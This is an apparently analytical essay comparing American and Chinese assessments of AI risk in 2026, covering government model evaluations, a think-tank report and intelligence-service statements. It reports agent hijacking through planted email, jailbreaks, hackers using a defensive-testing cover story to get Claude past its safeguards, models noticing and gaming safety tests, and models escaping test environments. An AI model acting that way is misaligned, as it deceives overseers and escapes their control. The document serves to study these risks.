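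The 12 is a ratio, so it could describe rates of 12% and 1%, or of 60% and 5%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know the actual rates.

The last group of tests concerned politics. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes how CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Mandarin and English, and measured what share of the Party's talking points appeared in the answers. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the scores do not reflect any filter on DeepSeek's website. In Chinese, R1 scored 9.3% and a version released four months later scored 25.7%. OpenAI and Anthropic models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

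Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented all this as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But none of the tests recorded any action by an adversary. Hijacking requires an attacker, but that can be anyone, and the planted email works just as well against a DeepSeek user in Shanghai. When an official calls the developer an adversary, he implies an intent that the tests didn't measure, and makes a result about careless engineering look like one about China.

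### The tests of 2026

CAISI's later evaluations are the best check on that reading. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu. Remler notes that the company earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises and is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded, although a weakness common to Chinese models should have appeared in this one. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models, which customers can use only through their developers' services.

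GLM-5.2's other safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that gave no reason for asking it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones.

The same month, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself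 once someone had given it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

CAISI also estimates how far behind Chinese models are. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and the analysts choose the scores that best fit the record of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

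P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rates models on a scale where a model has an even chance of solving a task at its own level, and each additional 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance, of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI bases V4 Pro's lag in months on the age of GPT-5, the American model at the same level.

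DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because it committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, but the gap varies by task. On graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, they scored 44% and 60%. GLM-5.2, released in June, was six months behind in general ability, where it matched an American model from December, and four months behind in hacking, where it matched one from February. AISI also found a lag of about four months in some cases, down from six to ten in 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*.

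CAISI stopped publishing results from its political tests, which were mostly about China, but kept publishing results from tests that would make sense for a model from any country. Its published reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship results, although the AI Action Plan had specifically asked for them. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the results were missing, and also asked about the removal or resignation of two CAISI directors within four months.

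### Models that nobody outside has seen

CAISI's eight months compare models that companies have released to the public. An analyst who worries about China can object that Chinese laboratories may have better ones they have not released, so the true gap is smaller. The possibility is real, but American laboratories have unreleased models too:

True gap = public gap + American hidden lead − Chinese hidden lead

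A country's hidden lead is the number of months by which its best private model is ahead of its best public one. If the Chinese hidden lead is three months and the American one is one month, a public gap of eight months shrinks to six. If the figures are reversed, the gap grows to ten. An analyst who knows neither figure has no reason to raise or lower the estimate. To conclude that the gap is smaller, the analyst has to assume that China's hidden lead is longer than that of the United States.

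The available evidence leans slightly the other way. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release, but CAISI still included it in the GLM-5.2 report. On a benchmark of building software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21, the public model GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57, so at least in this case, counting a withheld model made the gap larger.

Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release what they have. They compete by getting people to adopt their models, several need revenue to satisfy new shareholders, and Zhipu has said it is pushing every chip to its limit just to serve existing users. That leaves less computing power for a secret program. But a military laboratory would not have the same motives, and Beijing could change the companies' behavior. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee (2026) cite reports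 that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing restricts access, CAISI's public comparisons will become less informative.

A large hidden program should leave traces, such as chip purchases that no known product explains, or a sudden jump in ability when a company releases a model. Without such traces, the argument resembles Team B's treatment of Soviet submarine detection, in which finding nothing was a reason for alarm. The House committees reason similarly when they warn that models anyone can download may behave in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) called this warning "handwavy" and supposed that it was true of any AI system.

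Some evidence supports Uren's view. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models. One DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which weakens confidence in safety results for both countries' models.

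### "Red Lines" and absolute risk

Remler, a former AI policy adviser at the State Department, thinks the disputed gap between American and Chinese AI systems gets too much weight. In *Red Lines*, written for the Washington think tank CNAS and published in June 2026 with funding from Coefficient Giving, he argues that analysts should measure risk by what Chinese systems can do, not by how far they trail American ones. An AI system that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American company has a better one. He thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

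This is capabilities-based assessment applied to software, and the Kimi K3 result a month later shows its value. Although the model did badly compared with other models, it could sometimes break into a weakly defended network without help, and a Chinese company was about to give it away. Remler had written in June that Chinese systems might reach roughly this level during 2026.

He sorts the risks by the type of power involved and by whether the Party uses AI itself or gains from its spread.

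| | The Party-state uses AI directly | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (physical force) | Military planning, weapons, cyber operations | Hostile states, criminals and terrorists use open models |
| Cognitive (what people believe) | Surveillance, censorship, influence campaigns | Chances to collect data, Party views built into answers |
| Economic-technological | Dominance in industry | Foreign dependence on Chinese systems |

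Remler's evidence is strongest where it comes from documents about actual use. Chinese military procurement records show units buying systems based on Alibaba and DeepSeek models, and some units starting to use them for intelligence work. Leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe a DeepSeek-based system for building psychological profiles and running influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, with military and intelligence clients.

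Remler's argument is weaker where he has to infer danger from test scores. R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, against an average of 22.6% for human experts, but Remler accepts that nobody knows how such scores translate into a risk of misuse. On another test, the share of harmful biology questions that Tencent's models refused fell from 98% to 6% in new versions. The refusal rate recovered after outsiders published the results, which suggests that Tencent tests for safety only under outside scrutiny.

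His claim that alignment with Party ideology is deepening with every new model goes beyond the data. R1's score rose steeply in four months. But Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which is newer than the updated R1, scored about 14%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, much the same as the updated R1. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored only about 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. It warned that it had changed the set of questions, so these scores are not directly comparable with its earlier ones.

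Remler also relies on relative figures more than his argument allows. His summary lists the 12-to-1 hijacking ratio among the findings that show why risk should be understood in absolute terms, but the ratio compares a DeepSeek model with American models. The DeepSeek model was also a year old by then.

A more serious difficulty is that an absolute standard also applies to American systems. If the danger lies in what a system can do, the most dangerous systems in mid-2026 were American, because they scored highest on every hacking test in which CAISI compared them with Chinese models. Remler thinks Western researchers' "fixation" on American systems has exaggerated the threat from them. He points out that American developers publish more documentation, submit to outside tests and answer to courts. Those are good reasons to expect fewer accidents and less misuse, but they concern the developer's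 conduct and government rather than what the system can do. He judges Chinese systems by their capability, but when he judges American ones he also takes into account how well he expects their developers to behave.

He acknowledges that uncontrolled behavior by AI systems may not be unique to Chinese models, and says he discusses it only where Chinese conditions, particularly weak safeguards, make it worse.

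### What *Red Lines* infers about the Party

Remler infers the Party's aims from its laws, plans and speeches. The 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organization and citizen to cooperate with intelligence work. China's rules on generative AI require models to reflect "socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data. Xi Jinping has called technology the main arena of international competition. Remler concludes that the Party's core interests are unlimited in scope, that the state can use any Chinese company as an instrument, and that China's rules on AI safety are a means of political control.

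The laws are public and clearly worded, which makes them better evidence than Team B had about Soviet leaders. They show what the Party could demand of a company, which is a capability, but they show less about how often it makes such demands or why. Remler's categories make it easy to go from what the Party could do to what it does and why. He counts cheap models as part of the threat because low prices create dependence, which he says can happen "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Such an assessment will not distinguish a company that cuts its prices to win customers from one that does so on the Party's orders.

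His findings on biology partly conflict with his account of a Party that controls everything. He reports that Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against biological misuse, but that no Chinese company's technical papers mention testing for it. Rules meant only for political control would have little reason to cover biological weapons. And if companies can ignore the rules, the Party has less control over how engineers build models than he describes. He allows for some of this when he writes that the risks range from deliberate state action to negligence by developers.

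Remler dismisses those who want to cooperate with Beijing on shared AI risks as "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses the idea of safety. But a Party that wants control at home could also want to prevent an engineered plague.

Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business website, published a translation of his argument in September. In a note, the editor called it a product of "confrontational" thinking and said the talk of security threats served to justify suppressing China. The editor was inferring intent from a text, much as American analysts do when they read Chinese strategy papers.

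### Which findings are about China

The problems CAISI and Remler found can be sorted by whether they would still exist if a company in Texas had built an equally capable model with equally poor safeguards.

| Finding | Does it depend on a Chinese developer? |
|---|---|
| Answers repeat the Party's positions | Yes |
| Data sent to the developer's service passes through China | Yes |
| The state can demand help and hears of software flaws first | Yes |
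| Code is less secure when a request touches topics the Party dislikes | Partly |
| Customers come to depend on a cheap supplier | Partly |
| Agents obey instructions planted in email | No |
| Jailbreaks get past the safeguards | No |
| The model builds software attacks when asked | No |
| The model answers dangerous biology questions | No |
| Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards | No |

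The entries marked "yes" are serious. Vulnerability to agent hijacking is a general flaw, but Chinese law could help China in particular exploit it. The law requires companies to report software flaws to the government before they tell the public, so a Chinese intelligence service could learn how to hijack an agent before its users knew of the weakness. Running the model on one's own computers keeps the data out of China but leaves the political slant and any hidden flaws in place.

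The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely flawed code when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This may be deliberate, or the political training may have accidentally damaged the model's other skills. Any developer that trains a model heavily to avoid certain topics could cause the same kind of accident, though in this case Chinese law determines the topics.

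Officials sometimes treat a risk as specific to Chinese models when it is not. In his August letter, Khanna wrote that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, which is a loss of control. He asked the Commerce Department how it would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. As a leading member of a committee on China, he had reason to ask about Chinese models, but OpenAI's models had also broken out of a test a few weeks earlier.

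The headlines mostly stressed general weaknesses but linked them to China. After the first DeepSeek evaluation, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) and Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) put security ahead of censorship. By 2026, headlines usually focused on who was winning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covered the V4 Pro test, although the article also reported that an independent index showed a steady gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* led with the model's rank rather than the attack it had completed.

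In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) said Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both could be right, because percentages and months measure different things. None of these headlines mentioned censorship, the finding most specific to China. The sample is small, however, and Chow's headline, which began "Like US models", is an exception.

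### The strongest case for concern

The clearest example of a threat from a rival involved an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it attributed to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to spy on about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The hackers broke into a small number of their targets.

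Someone in China chose those targets, so analysts did not have to assume intent. The hackers also exploited a weakness in the technology by using a cover story to get past the strong safeguards of an American model. Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts. Remler argues that Anthropic's report therefore understates the threat. If the same hackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no company could watch them or cut them off.

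Developments later in 2026 support him. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing time. The House committees also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks that autumn. On September 8 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. If that method keeps working, an American lead will not keep dangerous abilities out of Chinese models for long.

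The House committees published their report on November 20. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) emphasized China's intent. The committee chairmen compared the models to Huawei equipment, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove that equipment. The chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order that became public in October had already barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

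A ban on Chinese models addresses the risks that depend on a Chinese developer, such as data collection, leverage over customers and flaws that Chinese intelligence learns of first. It would not have stopped the hackers who used Claude, and it would not stop an attacker abroad from downloading a model or protect an agency whose American AI agent follows instructions planted in an email. Remler's proposed guidelines for companies that host AI models are similarly limited. They would require tests for jailbreaks, hijacking and hidden backdoors, but only for models from "foreign adversary" developers, so a carelessly built American open-weight model would be exempt.

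DoorDash, one of the companies the House committees questioned, has authorized several families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it treats everything its models read, write or propose to do as untrusted. This precaution works the same way whichever country a model comes from.

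## What the American and Chinese intelligence services say about AI

Intelligence services tell governments which dangers deserve attention, a wider job than CAISI's testing of individual models. In 2026, both the American and the Chinese services publicly described what worried them about AI.

American intelligence agencies publish their view of threats every year in the Annual Threat Assessment. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the director of national intelligence to report on worldwide threats to American national security. ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the director's office, gives the views of all the agencies to the president, his cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces. The agency heads then present it to Congress. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, introduced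 it to senators on March 18 alongside the directors of the CIA, the FBI and two military intelligence agencies.

The American agencies' analytic standards define terms of probability as numerical ranges. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%. This makes their assessments easier to check than most official writing about AI, as long as the reader notices which part of a sentence the probability applies to.

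### The American assessments from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment, which came out a few months after ChatGPT, the American intelligence agencies called China the top threat to American technological competitiveness and treated AI as one of the technologies at stake. A year later they included a short section on disruptive technology. They began by warning that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms, protect privacy and prevent dangerous outcomes, but the examples that followed were about what countries were doing with AI. China was pursuing it for uses including mass surveillance and "intelligent weapons", and Russia was using it to make deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people.

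The 2025 edition had no general section on technology, so AI came up mainly under China. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the Chinese military likely planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks.

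Both judgments are about intentions, and the agencies gave each a level of confidence. Colonel Kirtland and Harold Kehm had asked for something like this in the 1950s. The judgment about 2030 also has a public source, the State Council's 2017 plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

The probability of 95% or more applies to the strategy's existence, not its success. The agencies could have written the same sentence if they gave the strategy a one-in-ten chance of working. They also chose the word "displace". A runner who says she means to win the race also means to beat the current champion, but the second description sounds more hostile.

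US intelligence agencies gave AI more prominence in their 2026 threat assessment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme, which the agencies increasingly discussed in strategic as well as technical terms. They called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", noted that armed forces were using it in combat, and named China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States. Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) interprets the assessment as a shift toward treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. Andrew Marshall's successors had made much the same argument about AI five years earlier.

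"Most capable competitor" describes China's capability, and model tests support it, since no other country has come as close to the best American models. The phrase does not cover what China will do with its AI, but a reader who has just seen China listed beside Russia, Iran and North Korea will probably assume hostile intent.

Defense One noted that the 2026 edition left out disinformation, which the agencies had linked to Chinese language models a year earlier. Gabbard's decision to wind down her office's center on foreign influence operations, announced in August 2025, is a likelier explanation than a loss of interest by the Chinese military, which nobody has suggested. A threat's absence from these reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the danger has fallen, since the agencies may drop a subject when the office that tracked it closes.

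### What the form of the report can hold

A threat report organized by country tends to leave out threats that don't come from a particular country. The analyst who drafts the chapter on China writes about what China is doing with AI, but no chapter covers a flaw common to all large models. American intelligence agencies are also better placed to write about a laboratory in Beijing than one in San Francisco, because they collect information abroad and face strict limits on collecting it about Americans.

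But the law requires a report on worldwide threats, not only on those with an opponent behind them. The 2023 and 2024 editions covered climate change and infectious disease, which have no such opponent. Analysts with the usual training wrote about droughts and pandemics every year without apparent difficulty. The 2025 edition omitted climate change. When a senator asked about this, Gabbard said she had focused on the most direct threats.

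The layout has also changed. The 2025 edition began with drug cartels and terrorists. According to k4i's *IC's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Puts China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the 2026 edition moved from threats to the American homeland outward to global risks. It also had a section on technological challenges, which gave the agencies a place to include risks from the technology itself. The judgments on AI that drew attention were still about competition, so the country-by-country format cannot be the whole explanation for this focus.

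Readers may be part of the reason American intelligence assessments focus on adversaries. A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 assessment for its focus on an "Axis of Aggressors" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), but complained that the agencies had hedged about current enemy cyber operations and the most likely course of a crisis over Taiwan. An agency that wants better reviews from such readers will write more about adversaries and do so more bluntly.

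### Chen Yixin's six risks

China's Ministry of State Security combines jobs that the United States divides between the CIA and the FBI. It spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and protects the rule of the Communist Party. On September 13, 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, published a signed article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the country's internet regulator. The Bloomberg report *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) called it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

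In the opening, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. Before discussing any dangers, he summarizes Xi Jinping's instructions that China must treat AI as a strategic industry, rely on itself, concentrate on applications and keep security as the baseline.

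Chen's article then lists six risks, which differ in who does the harm and in whether they would still exist if China had no foreign rivals.

| Risk | Who does the harm | Would it remain without a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Rumors and deepfakes that threaten political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | Partly |
| Automated hacking of critical infrastructure | Some countries and organizations | Partly |
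| Theft and leaks of secrets | Foreign spies, careless Chinese users, flawed software | Partly |
| Unequal technological development | Countries that restrict exports | No |
| Strain on law and public administration | Nobody in particular | Yes |
| A new form of warfare | Foreign armed forces | No |

Chen's first risk is the one he ties most closely to Party rule. He writes that hostile forces use AI to produce political rumors cheaply and in bulk, as part of a "cognitive war" that threatens China's political system and ideology. Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă* reports an example that Kyle Chan, the researcher who testified on China's AI goals, gave to the New York Times. A fabricated video might show Xi making an announcement he never made, and people might act on it before anyone could correct it.

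To show how far AI has spread, Chen cites more than 500 million users and more than 140 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) processed a day in June 2026. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, the length of two or three novels. People cannot read and type that much, so programs must account for most of the traffic. No ministry could check such a volume by hand, which may be why Chen wants a national platform to monitor AI risks.

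On hacking, he presents two American products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale and AI systems fight each other. He argues from capabilities, as an American G-2 would have in 1956, and does not claim that either company means to attack China. Because the tools exist and "some countries and organizations" can now find flaws and chain them into attacks quickly, he concludes that Chinese infrastructure is at serious risk.

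Chen had good reason to worry about such tools. Researchers in California had just revealed a hacking tool that could take over the accounts of millions of users of WeChat, China's main messaging service (Dima, 2026, *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*). Chinese analysts had been writing about Mythos since the spring. One of them, Li, is an official at a research institute that outsiders generally regard as an arm of Chen's ministry. In June, Li argued that the breakthrough, and the power it gave to a few technology giants, might intensify geopolitical competition (Li, 2026, *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*).

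The third risk covers both spying and accidental leaks. Chen accuses foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information. But he also blames Chinese users who feed sensitive material into foreign AI products, and he criticizes open-source agents such as OpenClaw, nicknamed "Lobster" in China, because outsiders can take control of the devices they run on. Dima reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of passing its own users' requests to Claude, including Chinese military surveillance images and confidential material from Chinese technology companies. If the accusation is true, an American company received Chinese secrets without spying.

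The fourth risk is export controls. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* points out that Chen criticizes the United States without naming it. He writes that certain countries use blacklists, technology controls and closed software to hold others back in the name of national security. The sixth risk concerns warfare. Chen's example is the US and Israeli conflict with Iran, in which he says AI went from a supporting role to a key one by helping to combine intelligence, choose targets and advise commanders.

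The fifth risk is the only one that doesn't involve an enemy. Chen warns that opaque algorithms and corrupted training data could reinforce social biases, that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible for a mistake, and that the law keeps falling behind. An American regulator could have written this passage, but American intelligence agencies would normally leave this kind of risk to somebody else.

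### What Chen left out, and what he wants done

The article appeared a day after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Bloomberg found no sign that the article and the appeal were coordinated, and Chen did not mention the appeal. Agence France-Presse noted that he did not address existential risks or whether to slow down. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, concluded that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

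According to *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, Chen's first remedy is for the Party to keep control of the internet and data and to turn its leadership into better governance of AI. He also wants closer cooperation among departments, regular public guidance on risks, new laws, and more research on chips and basic software. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also called for stronger security reviews and open international exchange of technology.

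Some of these measures would also reduce risks from the technology itself. A platform that detects a hijacked agent is useful whoever hijacked it, and a law that assigns responsibility for automated decisions would help ordinary citizens. Party control of data addresses the first risk on Chen's list but doesn't make models more reliable. It could also make faults harder to find if engineers hesitate to report problems that embarrass an official.

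In an earlier article in the internet regulator's journal, Chen was already warning of AI-driven "cognitive warfare" and called online rumors the most common hazard (Liu, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*). Cai reported that the Ministry of State Security said technology like ChatGPT might fundamentally change national security, and listed leaks, cyberattacks and manipulated data as the dangers. In October 2024 the ministry warned that AI tools could infer secrets from scattered personal data about people in sensitive jobs (Global Times, *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI*, 2024).

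Fear of rumors therefore predates today's models and has remained a leading concern as the technology changed. The passage on hacking did change with the evidence, because the new models Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could do things that earlier models could not. Fear of rivals has also been steady. In April 2026 Chen had written about threats in general for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists his categories, from foreign-backed subversion and "hegemonic coercion" to the technology contest among great powers. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported that he saw military AI as a key front in that contest.

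### Warnings about the technology from elsewhere in Beijing

Chen's article gives little sign that Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI, but other Chinese bodies have written about this risk. In September 2024, China's most influential AI standards body issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the possibility that AI systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, studied the second version, published a year later, and found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. They describe the second version as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks of AI.

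The concern about open models is awkward for Beijing because Chinese companies have built their position abroad by giving such models away. American officials also worry about downloads of these models. The framework is guidance, however, and companies don't necessarily test for the dangers it describes, as Remler found when he looked for biological safety tests in Chinese technical papers.

Xi's own statements are mixed. Bloomberg reports that in a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he complained about stretching the concept of national security. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French commentary on Chen's article, notes that Chen repeated Xi's language from that speech. The clearest public commitments on human control have come from meetings with American presidents. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision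 to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met President Trump in November 2026, the American treasury secretary said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions, although China's record of the meeting gives little detail.

Three days before that meeting, *Qiushi* went much further than Chen had. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The term usually means a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation faster than the last.

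People who follow Chinese politics disagree about how significant the *Qiushi* article is. Matt Sheehan, one of the two researchers who studied the governance framework, calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks. Others think the article gives the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. The translation is also uncertain because some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, as a looser "intelligence burst", which could describe rapid progress without any runaway process.

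A loose translation would weaken the title but not the article's warning about human survival. Whether the article reflects the leaders' views is harder to settle, because a journal can test an idea they have not adopted. The article also did not call for slowing AI development. It would be stronger evidence of their views if its language appeared in a Politburo readout, a binding rule for laboratories or another article by Chen. So far it shows that a Party editor could print the idea, which most Western observers would not have predicted when Chen's article came out two months earlier.

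Jacquesthibs also reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". If those plans work, the process that *Qiushi* described could begin in a Chinese company, without any hostile foreign force.

### Chinese defense writers on their own weaknesses

American assessments count military AI among China's strengths. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study based on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare, found that Chinese defense experts thought AI would matter greatly in future wars but doubted that their own armed forces could exploit it soon. The experts described problems with collecting and managing military data, testing systems, and linking sensors and weapons through secure networks. Some also feared that commanders could not trust AI systems,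 or that the systems might cause unintended escalation.

The last two fears concern risks from the technology, and they closely resemble what the American National Security Commission on AI wrote about reliability and escalation. An American analyst who read these articles would learn that some of the people advising the Chinese military face the same problem as the Pentagon. The analyst might also record the passages as evidence of Chinese weaknesses. Both uses are legitimate, but the first suggests discussing the problem with China and the second suggests exploiting it.

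The articles may overstate the obstacles, since researchers who want funding have a reason to stress them, just as an intelligence service that wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress threats. The articles also all predate the models that alarmed Chen in 2026, and the purchases of DeepSeek-based systems that Remler found suggest that some units have gone ahead despite the doubts. Still, the articles show that a country can have a capable model without an army that can use it, which is easy to miss in a phrase like "most capable competitor."

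### Where the two views match and where they don't

Placed side by side, several American and Chinese complaints are nearly interchangeable.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | China's military likely planned to use language models for fake news | Hostile forces use deepfakes and bots against China |
| Data | DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China | Chinese users send sensitive data to foreign AI products |
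| Hacking | Chinese open-weight models help attackers | Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber endanger Chinese infrastructure |
| Leadership | China aims to displace the United States by 2030 | Certain countries use controls to monopolize technology |

(The American entries on data and hacking come from congressional committees and government testers, the other two from the 2025 threat assessment.)

Each side's services can quote the other government's stated aim to lead in AI, so they are not simply inferring intentions from capabilities. The Americans can cite China's plan for 2030. Chen could have quoted Jake Sullivan on keeping "as large of a lead as possible", which describes a policy of holding China back more plainly than anything in Chen's article. The services go wrong when they infer that a government that wants to lead also wants to do harm, because there is less public evidence of that.

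Chen takes that step through his choice of words. A phrase like "hostile forces" already implies intent, so a writer who uses it doesn't have to estimate how many such forces there are, what they want or how likely they are to act. The American agencies at least wrote "likely" beside their claim about Chinese propaganda. They should state their uncertainty, because their report goes to a legislature that can question them. Chen was giving direction to officials below him, so his article is closer to an instruction than to an estimate, and what his analysts tell him in private may be more careful.

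The two views could reinforce each other in hacking. Chan reads Chen's warning as part of a case for Beijing to move faster in using AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself. A defender looks for flaws to repair them, but an intelligence service can save the same flaws for its own attacks. An American analyst who sees China building an automated system to search for flaws will not be able to tell which use it is for. If he assumes the worst, he will recommend a larger American program, which Chen can then cite in his next article. This is a security dilemma, since even defensive work can look like preparation for an attack.

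The two countries' views differ on domestic politics. Chen's first concern is that AI might remove the governing party from power. American intelligence agencies do not write annual assessments of that danger, and they would cause a scandal if they did. Chen's concern makes some American actions look hostile even though Americans would not think of them as security policy, such as a company offering a chatbot that answers questions about the Tiananmen Square killings. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing approaches talks on AI safety from an adversarial perspective and will never trade political security for an international agreement. Washington could offer such talks in good faith and still appear to be asking for access to something the Party considers essential to its survival.

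Chen's article also casts some doubt on the idea that American training explains the American focus on rivals. His officers did not learn intelligence work from the CIA's journal, yet five of his six risks involve a foreign opponent wholly or in part. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese strategists know the American methods. General Chen Zhou, an author of several Chinese defense white papers, told The Economist in 2012 that Andrew Marshall was a hero to his colleagues and that they had translated everything he wrote. But a security ministry hardly needs Marshall to teach it to look for enemies, since finding them is its job. In both countries, the people who write about models that escape control mostly work outside the intelligence services.

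## RAND's crisis exercises with national security officials

Analysts have months to agree on what a threat assessment will say, so it shows little about how they would reason in the first hours of an AI disaster, with people dead and nobody sure who was responsible. The most direct evidence of that comes from RAND, where researchers have put current and former officials through fictional AI crises and taken notes on the discussion.

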